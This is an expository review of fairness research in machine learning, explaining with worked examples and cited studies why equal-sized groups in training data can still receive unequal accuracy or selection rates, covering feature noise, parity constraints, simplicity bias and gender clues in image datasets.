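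Their test on real data is less convincing. It uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and treats not reoffending as the positive outcome. About 61% of white defendants and 48% of African American defendants did not reoffend. Haider and colleagues generated synthetic cases to equalise these rates, then drew samples with different shares of positives. In the version that added negative cases for white defendants, naive Bayes selected 62.4% of white defendants and 41.6% of African American defendants when half the cases were positive. But separate models for the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 61.8% and 61.6%, so the features were about equally informative overall. The theory also predicts that the gap should reverse when 75% of cases are positive, and it did not. Haider and colleagues attribute the gap partly to bias already in the data. The test therefore shows that equalising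 the share of positives was not enough to equalise predictions, but not that unequal features caused the gap.

They also measured how well single features predicted reoffending in each group. The number of juvenile felonies gave an accuracy of 61.3% for white defendants and 50.0% for African American defendants, which they take as evidence that features are not equally informative about the two groups. However, predicting that no white defendant will reoffend would already be right about 61% of the time, so this feature adds almost nothing for them. The number of prior offences gave 64.9% and 60.4%, which is about 4 points better for white defendants and 8 points better for African Americans than always guessing the group's more common outcome. By this measure, the number of prior offences is more informative about African Americans, even though it is the feature with the highest accuracy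 for white defendants.

### Equal noise can have unequal effects

Even features that are equally noisy for everyone can skew predictions. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, study models that predict a number, such as a final grade, rather than a yes or no. They assume unlimited data, correct targets and one true linear relationship for both groups. The model's input is each person's true ability plus random noise drawn from the same distribution for everyone.

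Suppose ability averages 1 in group A and 4 in group B, with variances of 0.5 and 1, and the aim is to predict ability from a test whose noise has a variance of 1. Khani and Liang use these figures with groups of unequal size; with equal groups, the average ability is 2.5 and its overall variance is 3. Because part of any unusually high or low score is probably luck, the best linear prediction pulls each score a quarter of the way towards the overall average:

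prediction = 0.75 · score + 0.625

The average prediction is too high for A (1.375) and too low for B (3.625). The groups' average errors differ by 0.75, even though the test is equally accurate for everyone and the groups are the same size.

In the case of one feature, Khani and Liang show that the gaps are

gap in average error = |Λβ · Δμ|

gap in squared error = |(Λβ)² · ΔV − (p₁ − p₀) · (Λβ · Δμ)²|

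where Λ is the noise's share of the variance in the observed scores, β is the true effect of ability on the outcome, and Δμ and ΔV are the differences between the groups' means and variances. The groups' shares of the population, p₁ and p₀, appear only in the last term of the second formula. Making the groups equal in number removes that term and leaves the rest.

Khani and Liang added noise to three real datasets whose features were already flawed. In data on crime in US communities, the two racial groups were equal in size but differed in their averages and variances, and more noise widened the gap in squared error between them. In data on law students' grades, more noise did not widen the gap between men and women, who were similar on average. These results fit the formulas, even though the real relationships were not exactly linear.

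Like the grades in the admissions example, a noisy test gives the model too little information about individuals. The model therefore also relies on what is typical of the people in its training data, which suits some groups better than others. A different learner could not avoid this by fitting the data more closely, because the line above is already the best linear prediction from the score alone.

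### Letting the model see the group

The obvious fix is to tell the model which group each person belongs to, or to train a separate model for each group. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst et al., 2022) shows that under well-behaved loss functions, including group membership as a feature removes the incentive to introduce differences between groups that were not in the labels. In Khani and Liang's example, the average error becomes zero for both groups because the model can learn a separate baseline for each.

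In the admissions example, separate models would improve accuracy for both groups. With 25% of applicants qualified, accuracy would rise from 79.6% under the shared naive Bayes model to 87.4% for B, and from 95.7% to 99.6% for A. This is a strong argument for using group membership if the main goal is to reduce wrong decisions. The gap between the groups would still be large, because grades would be no more informative than before.

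Two separate optimal models would not equalize the selection rates either, selecting about 25.0% of A and 21.4% of B. The average estimated probability would be 25% in both groups, but fewer people in B would have a probability above one half. This does not contradict the result of Ashurst et al., because the difference arises when the college turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. If places were scarce, knowing the group would make matters worse for B. With half of applicants qualified and places for 10%, ranking by probability would fill nearly every place from A, because the model would be almost certain that A's best applicants were qualified and rarely as certain about anyone in B.

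Haider and colleagues also warn that separate models may violate US civil rights law or Article 9 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts the use of sensitive personal data. Khani and Liang's results illustrate the concern about unequal treatment. In the noisy test example, a model that knows the group predicts a value 1.7 points higher for someone in B than for someone in A with the same score. This difference makes the predictions correct on average for each group.

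A model that uses group membership can also become outdated when the groups change. If the groups' average abilities become equal, a model that ignores group membership immediately stops making unequal average errors, but one that uses it carries over the old difference from its training data. Khani and Liang show that after K new batches of data, each the same size as the original, about 1/(K + 1) of the initial gap remains. Separate training also leaves each model with only its own group's examples and requires developers to know everyone's group. Comparing joint and separate training is still useful for measuring how much accuracy each group loses under a shared model, even where deploying the separate models would be illegal.

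### Requiring equal selection rates

Developers can instead keep one model and penalise unequal predictions during training. The simplest requirement is demographic parity, which means the same selection rate for every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' true rates of positives differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, in such cases, methods that try to hide group differences from the model cannot reduce the combined error across groups below a certain minimum.

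That conflict does not arise in the admissions example, where the true rates are the same, but parity is still of limited help. When a quarter of applicants were qualified, what Haider and colleagues call a reduction-based classifier, designed to enforce parity, selected 22.1% of A and 21.8% of B. Its false positive rates were 1.1% and 10.1%, a wider gap than under naive Bayes. The college would have offered places at nearly equal rates while accepting unqualified applicants from B far more often than those from A. Zhao and Gordon prove that learning fair representations leads to similar error rates if the groups' optimal decision rules are close, but the two groups of applicants need quite different rules.

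When groups differ in size as well as in their true rates of positives, a parity requirement has an inductive bias of its own. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, show that it pulls every group's selection rate towards the majority's true rate. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose a model could predict everyone perfectly but has to select the same share r of each group. The smallest possible error rate is then

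p_A · |r − b_A| + p_B · |r − b_B|

where p is a group's share of the data and b is its true rate of positives. Let A make up 80% of the data and have a rate of 30%, while B has a rate of 10%. Selecting 30% of both groups produces an error rate of 4%, all of it in B. Selecting 10% of both produces 16%, so the algorithm chooses 30%.

The theorem also covers requirements that allow some inequality. If the majority group's share is ½ + δ and the permitted violation of parity is ε, each group's selection rate lies within (½ + 1/(4δ)) · ε of the majority's true rate. The bound becomes useless as δ approaches zero, and the theorem does not apply to groups of equal size. In the example, equal groups would give the same error rate, 10%, for every r between 10% and 30%. Making the groups equal in size removes the pull towards the majority, but parity alone then does not determine the selection rate,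 which depends on something else about the learner.

Lei and colleagues tested the effect on data in which one group made up 80% of the cases. The table shows selection rates for an ordinary neural network, one trained with a parity penalty, and one trained with the same penalty plus their proposed correction. The correction minimises the worst loss over a range of possible group shares, so that the majority has less influence.

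| Prediction and group | Ordinary training | Parity penalty | Penalty with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), non-white majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 38.4% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), white minority | 25.3% | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| High income (Adult), male majority | 26.0% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| High income (Adult), female minority | 7.7% | 22.7% | 15.4% |

The penalty hardly changed predictions for the majority, but it doubled the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend and tripled the share of women predicted to have high incomes. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone checking only accuracy and parity could easily have missed these changes. In another test, a model predicted gender from photographs of celebrities, most of whom had blond hair. A parity penalty raised the share of people with other hair colours whom the model classified as women from 57.3%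 to 98.8%.

The correction moved the two groups' selection rates closer together and reduced accuracy by less than one further percentage point. It did not make the predictions more informative, and it did not establish whether a rate between the two was right for either group.

### Better features and repeated measurements

Haider and colleagues favour improving the features, for example by involving members of the affected groups in the design of a system. In the admissions example, a feature as informative about B as the test is about A would nearly close the gap without separate models or a parity requirement. Adding more applicants with the same features would not close it, because the new applicants from B would have equally noisy grades.

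Khani and Liang suggest measuring noisy features more than once, which lets developers estimate the noise and correct for it. In their example with equal groups, averaging four independent tests would reduce the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.25 and the gap in average error from 0.75 to about 0.23.

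## The preference for simple patterns and groups that are harder to learn

A neural network can usually represent a different rule for each group if the inputs contain the information it needs. But the argument that balanced data leads to balanced predictions also assumes that, among rules that fit the data, the learner does not favor those that suit one group over another. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, and they often settle on a simple rule when a more complex one would fit the training data equally well. This well-documented preference is called simplicity bias. It can disadvantage a group whose pattern is more complex, even when the data contain equal numbers from each group.

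### Simple functions come first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on yes-or-no tasks such as telling photographs of animals from photographs of objects. At each stage of training, they measured how much of the network's success a linear classifier could explain:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

F stands for the network's predictions, L for the linear classifier's predictions and Y for the true labels. I(F; Y) is the information that F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information that F adds about Y once L is known. If I(F; Y | L) is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

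Early in training, a linear classifier explained almost all of the network's success. One task divided ten kinds of image into two arbitrary sets of five. When the network matched the linear classifier's performance on this task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's success, whereas a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31%. The network later learned non-linear patterns, but it kept the linear ones it had learned first, even after it fitted every training example.

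*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent. For example, some concern how rapidly a function's output varies across the inputs, and others how sensitive it is to small changes in them. A group's pattern could therefore be simple by one definition and complex by another.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by the length of a description. On their account, a learner behaves as if it were minimising

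bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels, given the rule

An ideal compressor needs a fixed number of bits to describe a rule, but the number it needs to correct the rule's mistakes grows with the number of examples. A complex rule that makes fewer mistakes therefore shortens the total description only when there are enough data. In experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grew, in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

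By the same reasoning, a learner can make more errors on one group than on another even when both have the same number of examples. Suppose a simple rule is right for everyone in group A but often wrong for group B, and correcting it for B takes 500 extra bits. If the correction saves 0.1 bits per example from B, it reduces the total number of bits only when B has more than 5,000 examples. With 3,000 examples from each group, the learner therefore keeps the simple rule, and all its errors are on B, whereas with 6,000 from each it adopts the correction.

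### Measuring the extra gap

If one group is harder to learn, a model will probably be less accurate for that group however its developers train it. To find out whether training on both groups together makes the gap larger, Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compare it with the gap between separately trained models. They take equal numbers of examples from groups A and B and define three quantities:

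estimated disparity = accuracy for A of a model trained on A alone − accuracy for B of a model trained on B alone

observed disparity = accuracy for A of a joint model − accuracy for B of the same joint model

amplification factor = observed disparity / estimated disparity

All accuracies come from test data and are averages over several training runs. The invented figures below give an amplification factor of 14/7, or 2.

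| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| One joint model | 94% | 80% | 14 points |

In this example, joint training lowers accuracy by one percentage point for group A and eight for group B. But the factor can also exceed 1 when joint training improves accuracy for both groups. This would have happened if the joint model had been 97% accurate for A and 89% for B, giving a factor of 8/7, or about 1.14. The factor also becomes unstable when the separate models are almost equally accurate, because its denominator is then close to zero.

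### Flowers, mammals and carnivores

Bell and Sagun first tested for amplification with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into 20 broad categories. They made artificial groups from pairs of categories. In one experiment, the easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, which a network could tell apart almost perfectly. The hard group was medium-sized mammals and carnivores, which it confused much more often. They merged the two pairs into one task with two labels, one for aquatic and medium-sized mammals and the other for flowers and carnivores. Every combination of group and label was equally common.

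Researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, on ten different splits of the data. It learned the easy group's training images much faster, but eventually classified all the training images in both groups correctly. It was still less accurate on the hard group's test images, so the remaining difference was in how well it generalised. This gap was larger than the gap between models trained separately on each group. The separate models' smaller training sets can't explain the result, because those models were more accurate on average than the joint one.

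The merged task is harder than the two original tasks because the joint model also has to tell flowers from medium-sized mammals, and aquatic mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun adjusted for the difficulty of these extra distinctions when they estimated the amplification factor by regression over 30 such tasks. The table summarises their findings.

| Model or change | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
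| ResNet-18 | 1.19 ± 0.12 |
| LeNet, a much smaller and older image network | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Wider versions of ResNet-18 | Falls to almost 1 |
| Longer training of ResNet-18 | Peaks at about 1.2 early on, then settles slightly above 1 |
| Stronger penalty on large weights | Hardly changes |
| Penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the input | Falls below 1 |

The evidence that LeNet narrows the gap is statistically stronger than the evidence that ResNet-18 widens it. If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's charts, ResNet-18's factor is less than two standard errors above 1, while LeNet's is four standard errors below it. This is not a reason to prefer LeNet, however, because the simpler models had poor average accuracy. Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may have failed to learn the task well for either group.

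The last row of the table also complicates the explanation. Low settings of the gradient penalty push the network towards simpler functions, and high settings push it towards more complex ones. If a preference for simplicity causes amplification, low settings should increase the amplification factor, but the factor fell below 1 at every setting. The penalty may be a useful remedy, though the result does not confirm that it works by counteracting simplicity bias.

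In these experiments, the "complex" group is the one for which a separately trained model is less accurate. This is an indirect measure of complexity, because blurred images or missing information could also lower accuracy. The researchers also could not identify the hard pairs of categories by inspecting the data. The distance between the average images of each pair explained about 6% of the variation in difficulty across models. Different models also ranked the pairs differently, although the rankings always overlapped to some extent. Developers may therefore learn which group is harder only after training the model they intend to use.

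### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun also tested two datasets with social groups, because groups of people do not come in pairs of categories. One, FairFace, contains 97,698 photographs of faces that paid annotators had sorted by perceived age, gender and race. The researchers discarded images until the seven race categories had equal numbers of examples and the same distribution of ages, then trained ResNet-18 from scratch to place each face in one of nine age ranges.

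The joint model was less accurate for faces labelled Black than for most other groups. In five of the six comparisons, the gap was larger than under separate training. In comparisons with faces labelled white, the gap was always smaller than under separate training. The same balanced dataset and network therefore worsened the relative position of one group but not that of another. Bell and Sagun warn that the race labels are annotators' impressions, and the dataset's creators did not report the annotators' training or cultural background.

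Their other dataset, Dollar Street, contains 23,724 photographs from homes around the world, labelled with 138 kinds of object. The groups were quarters of the household income range, with equal numbers of images from each. Compared with separate training, joint training consistently worsened performance on the poorest quarter relative to the other three. It also slightly worsened performance on the richest quarter relative to the two middle quarters.

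Dollar Street is weaker evidence than FairFace. The network's features came from earlier training on ImageNet, a large image collection that under-represents many parts of the world. That could explain why poorer homes were harder to classify, but Bell and Sagun argue that it can't explain why joint training widened the gap, since the separate models used the same features. A more serious problem is that they had too few images to equalise the mix of objects across income groups. A separate model can learn how common each object is in one income group, whereas the joint model learns an average over all four. This difference alone could change the gap, regardless of any preference for simple functions.

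### Extra data for the harder group

Once developers know which group is harder for a model to learn, they can unbalance the data in its favour. Bell and Sagun returned the discarded photographs of faces labelled Black to the training set, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many examples as each of the others. The gap shrank in every comparison. They also tried oversampling, which draws the same examples more often during training. Doubling the chance of drawing a face from that group also narrowed the gap, but by less. They present both results as preliminary, not as ready-made remedies.

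Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, found a sharper difference between new examples and repeated ones. They studied classes of images, not groups of people. Every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, yet ResNet-18 recognised 95% of the motorcycles and only 51% of the boys. They estimated how hard each image was from the difference between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class, averaged over the course of training. They then removed easy images from the easy classes and added images to the hard classes.

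Copying existing images made little difference to the gap in sensitivity between easy and hard classes, and sometimes widened it. Blending existing images to make new ones, as SMOTE does, was no better. On the full datasets, adding the hardest images that a generative model had produced for each class worked best. It narrowed the gap from 16.5 to 13.8 percentage points in CIFAR-100, and from 4.3 to 2.9 points in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Adding real images that had been held back from reduced versions of CIFAR-100 narrowed the gap by about 4 points, so the synthetic images were probably less informative than real ones.

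As the gap in sensitivity between classes shrank, the gap in precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, grew. When a class has more training images, the network predicts that class more often, so it finds more of the true cases but also produces more false alarms. Adding people from one group, with the same mix of labels as before, does not push the model towards any particular label. The same trade-off would therefore not necessarily arise with groups of people, and part of the improvement for classes may not carry over to them.

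Balancing the difficulty of cases does not always reduce a performance gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline tumours in medical images. Younger patients' tumours were 66% larger and varied more in size. Using equal numbers of patients from each age group did not remove the performance gap between the groups, and also balancing the difficulty of the cases left it unchanged.

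### A theory with two groups

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, study a model simple enough for them to calculate the gap. Each person has d features, drawn from a bell curve whose spread depends on the group. The answer is a number, equal to a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and each group can have its own weights and its own amount of noise. Ridge regression estimates the weights by minimising

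average squared error + λ · (sum of squared weights)

In the main version of the theory, training adjusts only m parameters, which a fixed random matrix converts into the d weights. This is equivalent to a neural network with one hidden layer and only linear steps. The researchers can therefore vary the size of the model separately from the number of features.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the squared errors for the two groups, f₁ and f₂ the models trained on each group separately, and f the joint model. The theory uses these quantities, where E is an average over training sets:

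EDD = |E R₂(f₂) − E R₁(f₁)|

ODD = |E R₂(f) − E R₁(f)|

ADD = ODD / EDD

EDD (expected difficulty disparity) corresponds to Bell and Sagun's estimated disparity, ODD (observed difficulty disparity) to their observed disparity, and ADD (amplification of difficulty disparity) to the amplification factor.

The central prediction is that ADD can exceed 1 even when the groups are equal in size and the data contain no spurious correlations. Simulations closely matched the formulas. But the groups in this balanced case also have different true weights, so no single linear rule can be right for both. Some of the amplification may come from these conflicting patterns rather than from a preference for simple ones.

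A special case in the paper's appendix avoids this problem. Group 1's information is concentrated in a few features, which makes it the easier group, while group 2's is spread over many. The groups are equal in size, and the penalty is close to zero. As the numbers of features and examples grow, the difference between the true weights stops mattering, and

ADD ≈ c / |c − 1|

where c is the variance of the noise in group 2's answers divided by that in group 1's. The table applies the formulas behind this result to a dataset with one feature for every five examples and a noise variance of 1 in group 1.

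| Noise variance in group 2 | Errors of separate models, groups 1 and 2 | Errors of joint model, groups 1 and 2 | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67, 1.33 | 0, 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0, 0.17 | 0.33 |

Joint training removes the error for group 1 and leaves the error for group 2 unchanged. Most features vary far more in group 2, so its examples determine those features' weights for both groups, while group 1's examples barely help group 2. In the first row, the gap doubles although neither group is worse off. In the second row, group 1 has the larger error before joint training and group 2 has it afterwards. The ADD of 1 misleadingly suggests that nothing changed, because the absolute values in the definitions hide which group has the larger error.

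### Model size and training time

The effect of model size depends on the number of training examples. In models of this kind, error rises sharply when a model has about as many adjustable parameters as training examples, because it can only just fit the data and the noise distorts its weights. With 10,000 examples, half from each group, the separate models reach this point at about 5,000 parameters and the joint model at about 10,000. If there are more than 10,000 features, ADD falls below 1 near 5,000 parameters, where the gap between the separate models is largest, and peaks above 1 near 10,000 parameters.

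Subramonian and colleagues found that even larger models still amplified the gap when there were more features than examples. Amplification was greatest when the numbers of features and examples were about equal. With fewer features than examples, the joint model's gap shrank as the model grew, then levelled off. A larger model can therefore help or hurt, even when the groups are equal in size.

With a heavy penalty, ADD was close to 1 at every model size. As the penalty weakened, models with more parameters than examples amplified the gap more, and models with fewer reduced it more. In linear models, reducing the penalty has roughly the same effect as training for longer, so the theory treats training time as 1/λ. Stopping early should therefore limit amplification in large models.

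In Bell and Sagun's experiment, ResNet-18's amplification factor peaked early in training and then declined. This conflicts with the theory, which predicts that amplification in large models grows with training and then levels off. ResNet-18 resembles those models because it fitted its training data perfectly. The conflict may arise because a deep network, unlike a linear model, continues to learn non-linear patterns after its early, mostly linear phase, and those patterns may help the harder group catch up. Given these conflicting results, early stopping is not a reliable remedy, and developers who want to use it would have to measure the gap at several points in training.

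Joint training can also narrow an accuracy gap between groups, but only if the groups share a pattern. Subramonian and colleagues trained a small image network to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest. They randomly coloured the digits red or green, then deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Models trained separately on each colour differed considerably in accuracy, but a model trained on both was almost equally accurate for each. A digit's shape means the same in either colour, so the network could use what it learned from the red examples to classify the green ones.

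### Which group the model learns first

The effect of training time also depends on how each group's data are distributed. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) calculates how a linear classifier's errors change with each new example. In its model, each group is a cloud of points with its own centre, variance and correct classification rule, and the two groups' rules may differ slightly.

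When the two clouds have the same centre and the rules are nearly the same, the error falls faster at first for the group with the higher variance. The ratio of the speeds is about √(V_A / V_B), where V is a group's variance. With a small learning rate, the classifier ends up closer to A's rule if

p_A · √V_A > p_B · √V_B

where p is a group's share of the data. Suppose A has a variance of 4 and B a variance of 1. The error for A then falls about twice as fast, and with equal shares the classifier also favours A in the end. B would have to make up more than two thirds of the data to reverse this.

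If the clouds have different centres, the classifier can go through an earlier phase in which it uses a cloud's position as a shortcut for predicting the label. This phase favours the group whose labels are more lopsided. In an experiment with rotated digits, Jain and colleagues removed this source of skew by making both labels equally common within each group, but the effects of variance and group size remained.

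The next experiment varied the brightness of the digits, which represents variance. One group made up only 10% of the data but was five times as bright as the other. A small non-linear network did better on the bright minority at first and on the dim majority later, as the formula predicts, since 0.1 × 1 is less than 0.9 × 0.2. In an experiment with photographs, the darker group needed more than half of the examples to reach the same loss as the brighter one. A difference in lighting can therefore affect which group a network favours, even without making the underlying pattern more complex.

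*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same model of the data but trains the classifier fully on a fixed dataset. The classifier was equally accurate for groups of equal size and variance, even when their correct rules differed. Changing one group's variance created a gap in accuracy, this time in favour of the group with the lower variance. A tightly clustered group was easier to learn from few examples, and in some cases the classifier was more accurate for that group even when it made up only 10% of the data.

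The two results may both be true. Jain and colleagues' formula assumes that the groups have the same centre and that new examples keep arriving. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues study groups with different centres, where a tight cluster is likely to lie mostly on one side of the boundary between labels, which makes its labels easy to guess. Neither paper supports a general rule that more varied groups do worse.

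*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows how gradient descent can neglect features specific to a minority, but its theory assumes that the groups differ in size.

Separate models would end the competition between groups, but they would also end the sharing of information. In Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' calculations, splitting the data usually made predictions worse for the smaller group when the groups' rules were similar. Their proposed compromise is to train two models and add a penalty

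(γ/2) · ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

where W₁ and W₂ are the models' weights. A larger γ pulls the models closer together, and γ = 0 leaves them independent. In the synthetic data, the value that minimised the accuracy gap also came close to minimising several other measures of unfairness. Preliminary tests on photographs of celebrities were encouraging.

### Transformers and larger models

Most of the evidence on amplification comes from linear theory and fairly small image networks. Bell and Sagun also included a classifier built on features from a much larger network, pretrained on a billion public Instagram images. Across the models they compared, the amplification factor tended to rise with average accuracy, and they note that choosing one of the pretrained models would increase it. But they trained only a small final classifier on those features, so the comparison provides little evidence about training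 a large network from start to finish.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a simplicity bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that this bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older kind of language network. The choice of activation function, the non-linear step inside a network, can change how strong the bias is. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) discusses parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of selected inputs are switched on, which extends the exclusive-or pattern to more than two inputs. Other researchers had shown that noisy parity datasets can be constructed from which transformers fail to learn the pattern at all.

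These results make it plausible that a large model could learn a group's pattern poorly when that pattern is complicated, but they concern mathematical functions, not people. Real groups seldom differ as sharply as a linear pattern and a parity, and a model may learn the complex pattern if it has much more data. To measure amplification directly, researchers would have to train the same large model several times on each group alone and on both together, which is expensive.

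## Image and face recognition trained on balanced datasets

The argument that balanced data leads to balanced predictions depends on equal numbers of examples carrying equal information about each group. That is hard to ensure with photographs, which show far more than their labels record. Even when a collection has as many pictures of men as of women, the two sets of pictures may differ in other ways that researchers can't easily measure.

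### How much a model's predictions reveal about gender

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied how much a network's predictions reveal about the gender of people in photographs. They trained networks to name either objects in photographs from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object, or actions in photographs from imSitu, which gives each photograph a single verb such as "cooking". In the main experiments, the task did not include identifying anyone's gender.

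Dataset leakage measures how much the correct labels for photographs reveal about the gender of the people in them. COCO photographs with plates, for example, show more women than men, so the label "plate" is a clue to gender. A separate network, the attacker, guesses each person's gender from the labels alone, and dataset leakage is its share of correct guesses. The attacker works with equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing gives 50%. Model leakage is the attacker's share of correct guesses when it receives a trained model's predictions instead of the correct labels.

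Comparing these two figures directly would be misleading, because models make mistakes, and mistakes blur the clues. Wang and colleagues therefore flip correct labels at random until the labels are only as accurate as the model, then measure their leakage again:

bias amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

A positive value means the predictions reveal more about gender than they would if the model's mistakes were random. This measure differs from the amplification factor, which compares gaps in accuracy.

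The researchers then discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. In COCO, where one photograph can have several labels, the closest ratio they could get was 1.08 to 1. The accuracy measure in the table is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
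| Images of men, women | 16,225, 6,601 | 3,078, 3,078 | 14,199, 10,102 | 7,342, 7,342 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 score | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing brought leakage from the correct labels close to chance but left bias amplification slightly higher than before. Model leakage did fall, by 7 points in COCO but only 2 in imSitu. Balancing also removed almost three quarters of COCO's images, and the F1 score fell by 11 points.

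The size of the amplification is uncertain because the attacker receives the correct labels as yes-or-no answers but the model's predictions as raw scores. A model's confidence that a picture contains a plate can be a clue to gender even when its final answer is not. Some of the amplification may therefore come from this difference in format, which could also help explain why the amplification hardly changed.

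Leakage also measures whether predictions depend on gender. Li and colleagues distinguish this dependence from uneven accuracy. A model's predictions could reveal a great deal about gender and still be equally accurate for men and women.

### Clues that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on unlabelled features related to gender. In their example, a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. If the children are not labelled, a model could learn to associate them with cooking. Children appear with women more often than with men, so the model would predict cooking too often for women.

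Invented numbers show how this can happen even when every combination of gender and label is equally common.

| | Images | Images with children |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 30 |
| Women doing something else | 100 | 30 |
| Men doing something else | 100 | 10 |

Of the 130 images with children, 90 show cooking, so a child's presence is useful evidence of cooking. A model that used only this evidence would predict cooking for 45% of the women and 20% of the men. Its sensitivity would be 60% for women and 30% for men.

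The cause lies partly in the data and partly in the model. A model can exploit the link between children, women and cooking only because it is present in the photographs. But kitchens also contain pans and stoves, and a model that relied on those might treat men and women alike. A network's choice of clues depends on its inductive bias as well as on how reliable the clues are. Wang and colleagues did not separate these influences. They used the same network design throughout, and suggested the children as a likely explanation without measuring their effect. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may have introduced other associations.

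In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give better evidence that such clues exist. They hid parts of COCO photographs and trained classifiers to tell images of men from images of women. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks two random images, one from each gender, in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| What the classifier could see | AUC |
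|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

Average colour probably predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. The researchers repeated the tests with covered people and scenes on gender-balanced data and found similar results. They claim that such clues are too widespread to remove entirely, but not that every clue makes a model less accurate for one gender.

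### Training a network to hide gender

Wang and colleagues' own remedy was adversarial training. They added a critic, a small network that tries to predict gender from the main network's internal representation. The main network then minimises

task loss − λ · critic's loss

The model does best when it recognises objects well and the critic guesses gender badly. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender and less on recognising objects.

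In COCO, the critic reduced bias amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points and lowered the F1 score by 1.2 points. In imSitu, amplification fell from 20.47 to 6.63 points and the F1 score fell by 2.3 points. Blacking out a rectangle around each person in COCO did worse on both measures, with amplification of 5.29 points and an F1 score almost 12 points lower. Combining the critic with balanced data gave the lowest amplification, 2.51 points in COCO and 4.64 in imSitu, but the F1 scores were only 39.0 and 30.4.

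These results are encouraging, though accuracy falls modestly if the data stay unbalanced. The remaining leakage could be higher than reported, because a better attacker might find clues that this one missed. Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the information the method removed came from the scene rather than the person. This supports the idea that unlabelled surroundings matter, but it also means that the method can erase things a model needs to recognise objects. Meister and colleagues recommend using models that explicitly account for group differences and reporting test results separately for each group.

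### When balancing works

Balancing can work very well against a single known clue, such as the colour of the digits in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment. A simple model by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, helps explain why. In the model, each image has a true feature, such as the shape of a bird, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature, such as the background, which matches the label in a fraction α of the training images. Each feature has a strength β, which describes how readily the network learns from it.

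An untrained network favours neither label, so at the start of training every image pushes on it equally hard. Images whose background matches the label push the network towards using the background, and the others push it away. The net push is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. The network therefore learns the spurious feature faster than the true one if

β_spurious · (2α − 1) > β_true

If the background is three times as strong as the bird and matches the label in 95% of images, its pull is 2.7 times that of the bird, and the network's loss on the mismatched images initially rises. The two pulls are equal when the background matches the label in two thirds of images, and the background has no pull when it matches in half.

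The formula describes only the first steps of training in an idealised, infinitely wide network that processes the two features separately. Fazla and Hashemi also assume that α is above one half, so using the formula for the balanced case goes slightly beyond their result, although the same sum still applies.

In the cooking example, gender matches the label half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. The presence or absence of a child matches the label in 250 of the 400 images, so α is 0.625 and 2α − 1 is 0.25. Balancing by gender does not remove that association. The developers would also have to notice the children, label the images for their presence and balance the dataset on that label, then do the same for every other feature that helps predict the label.

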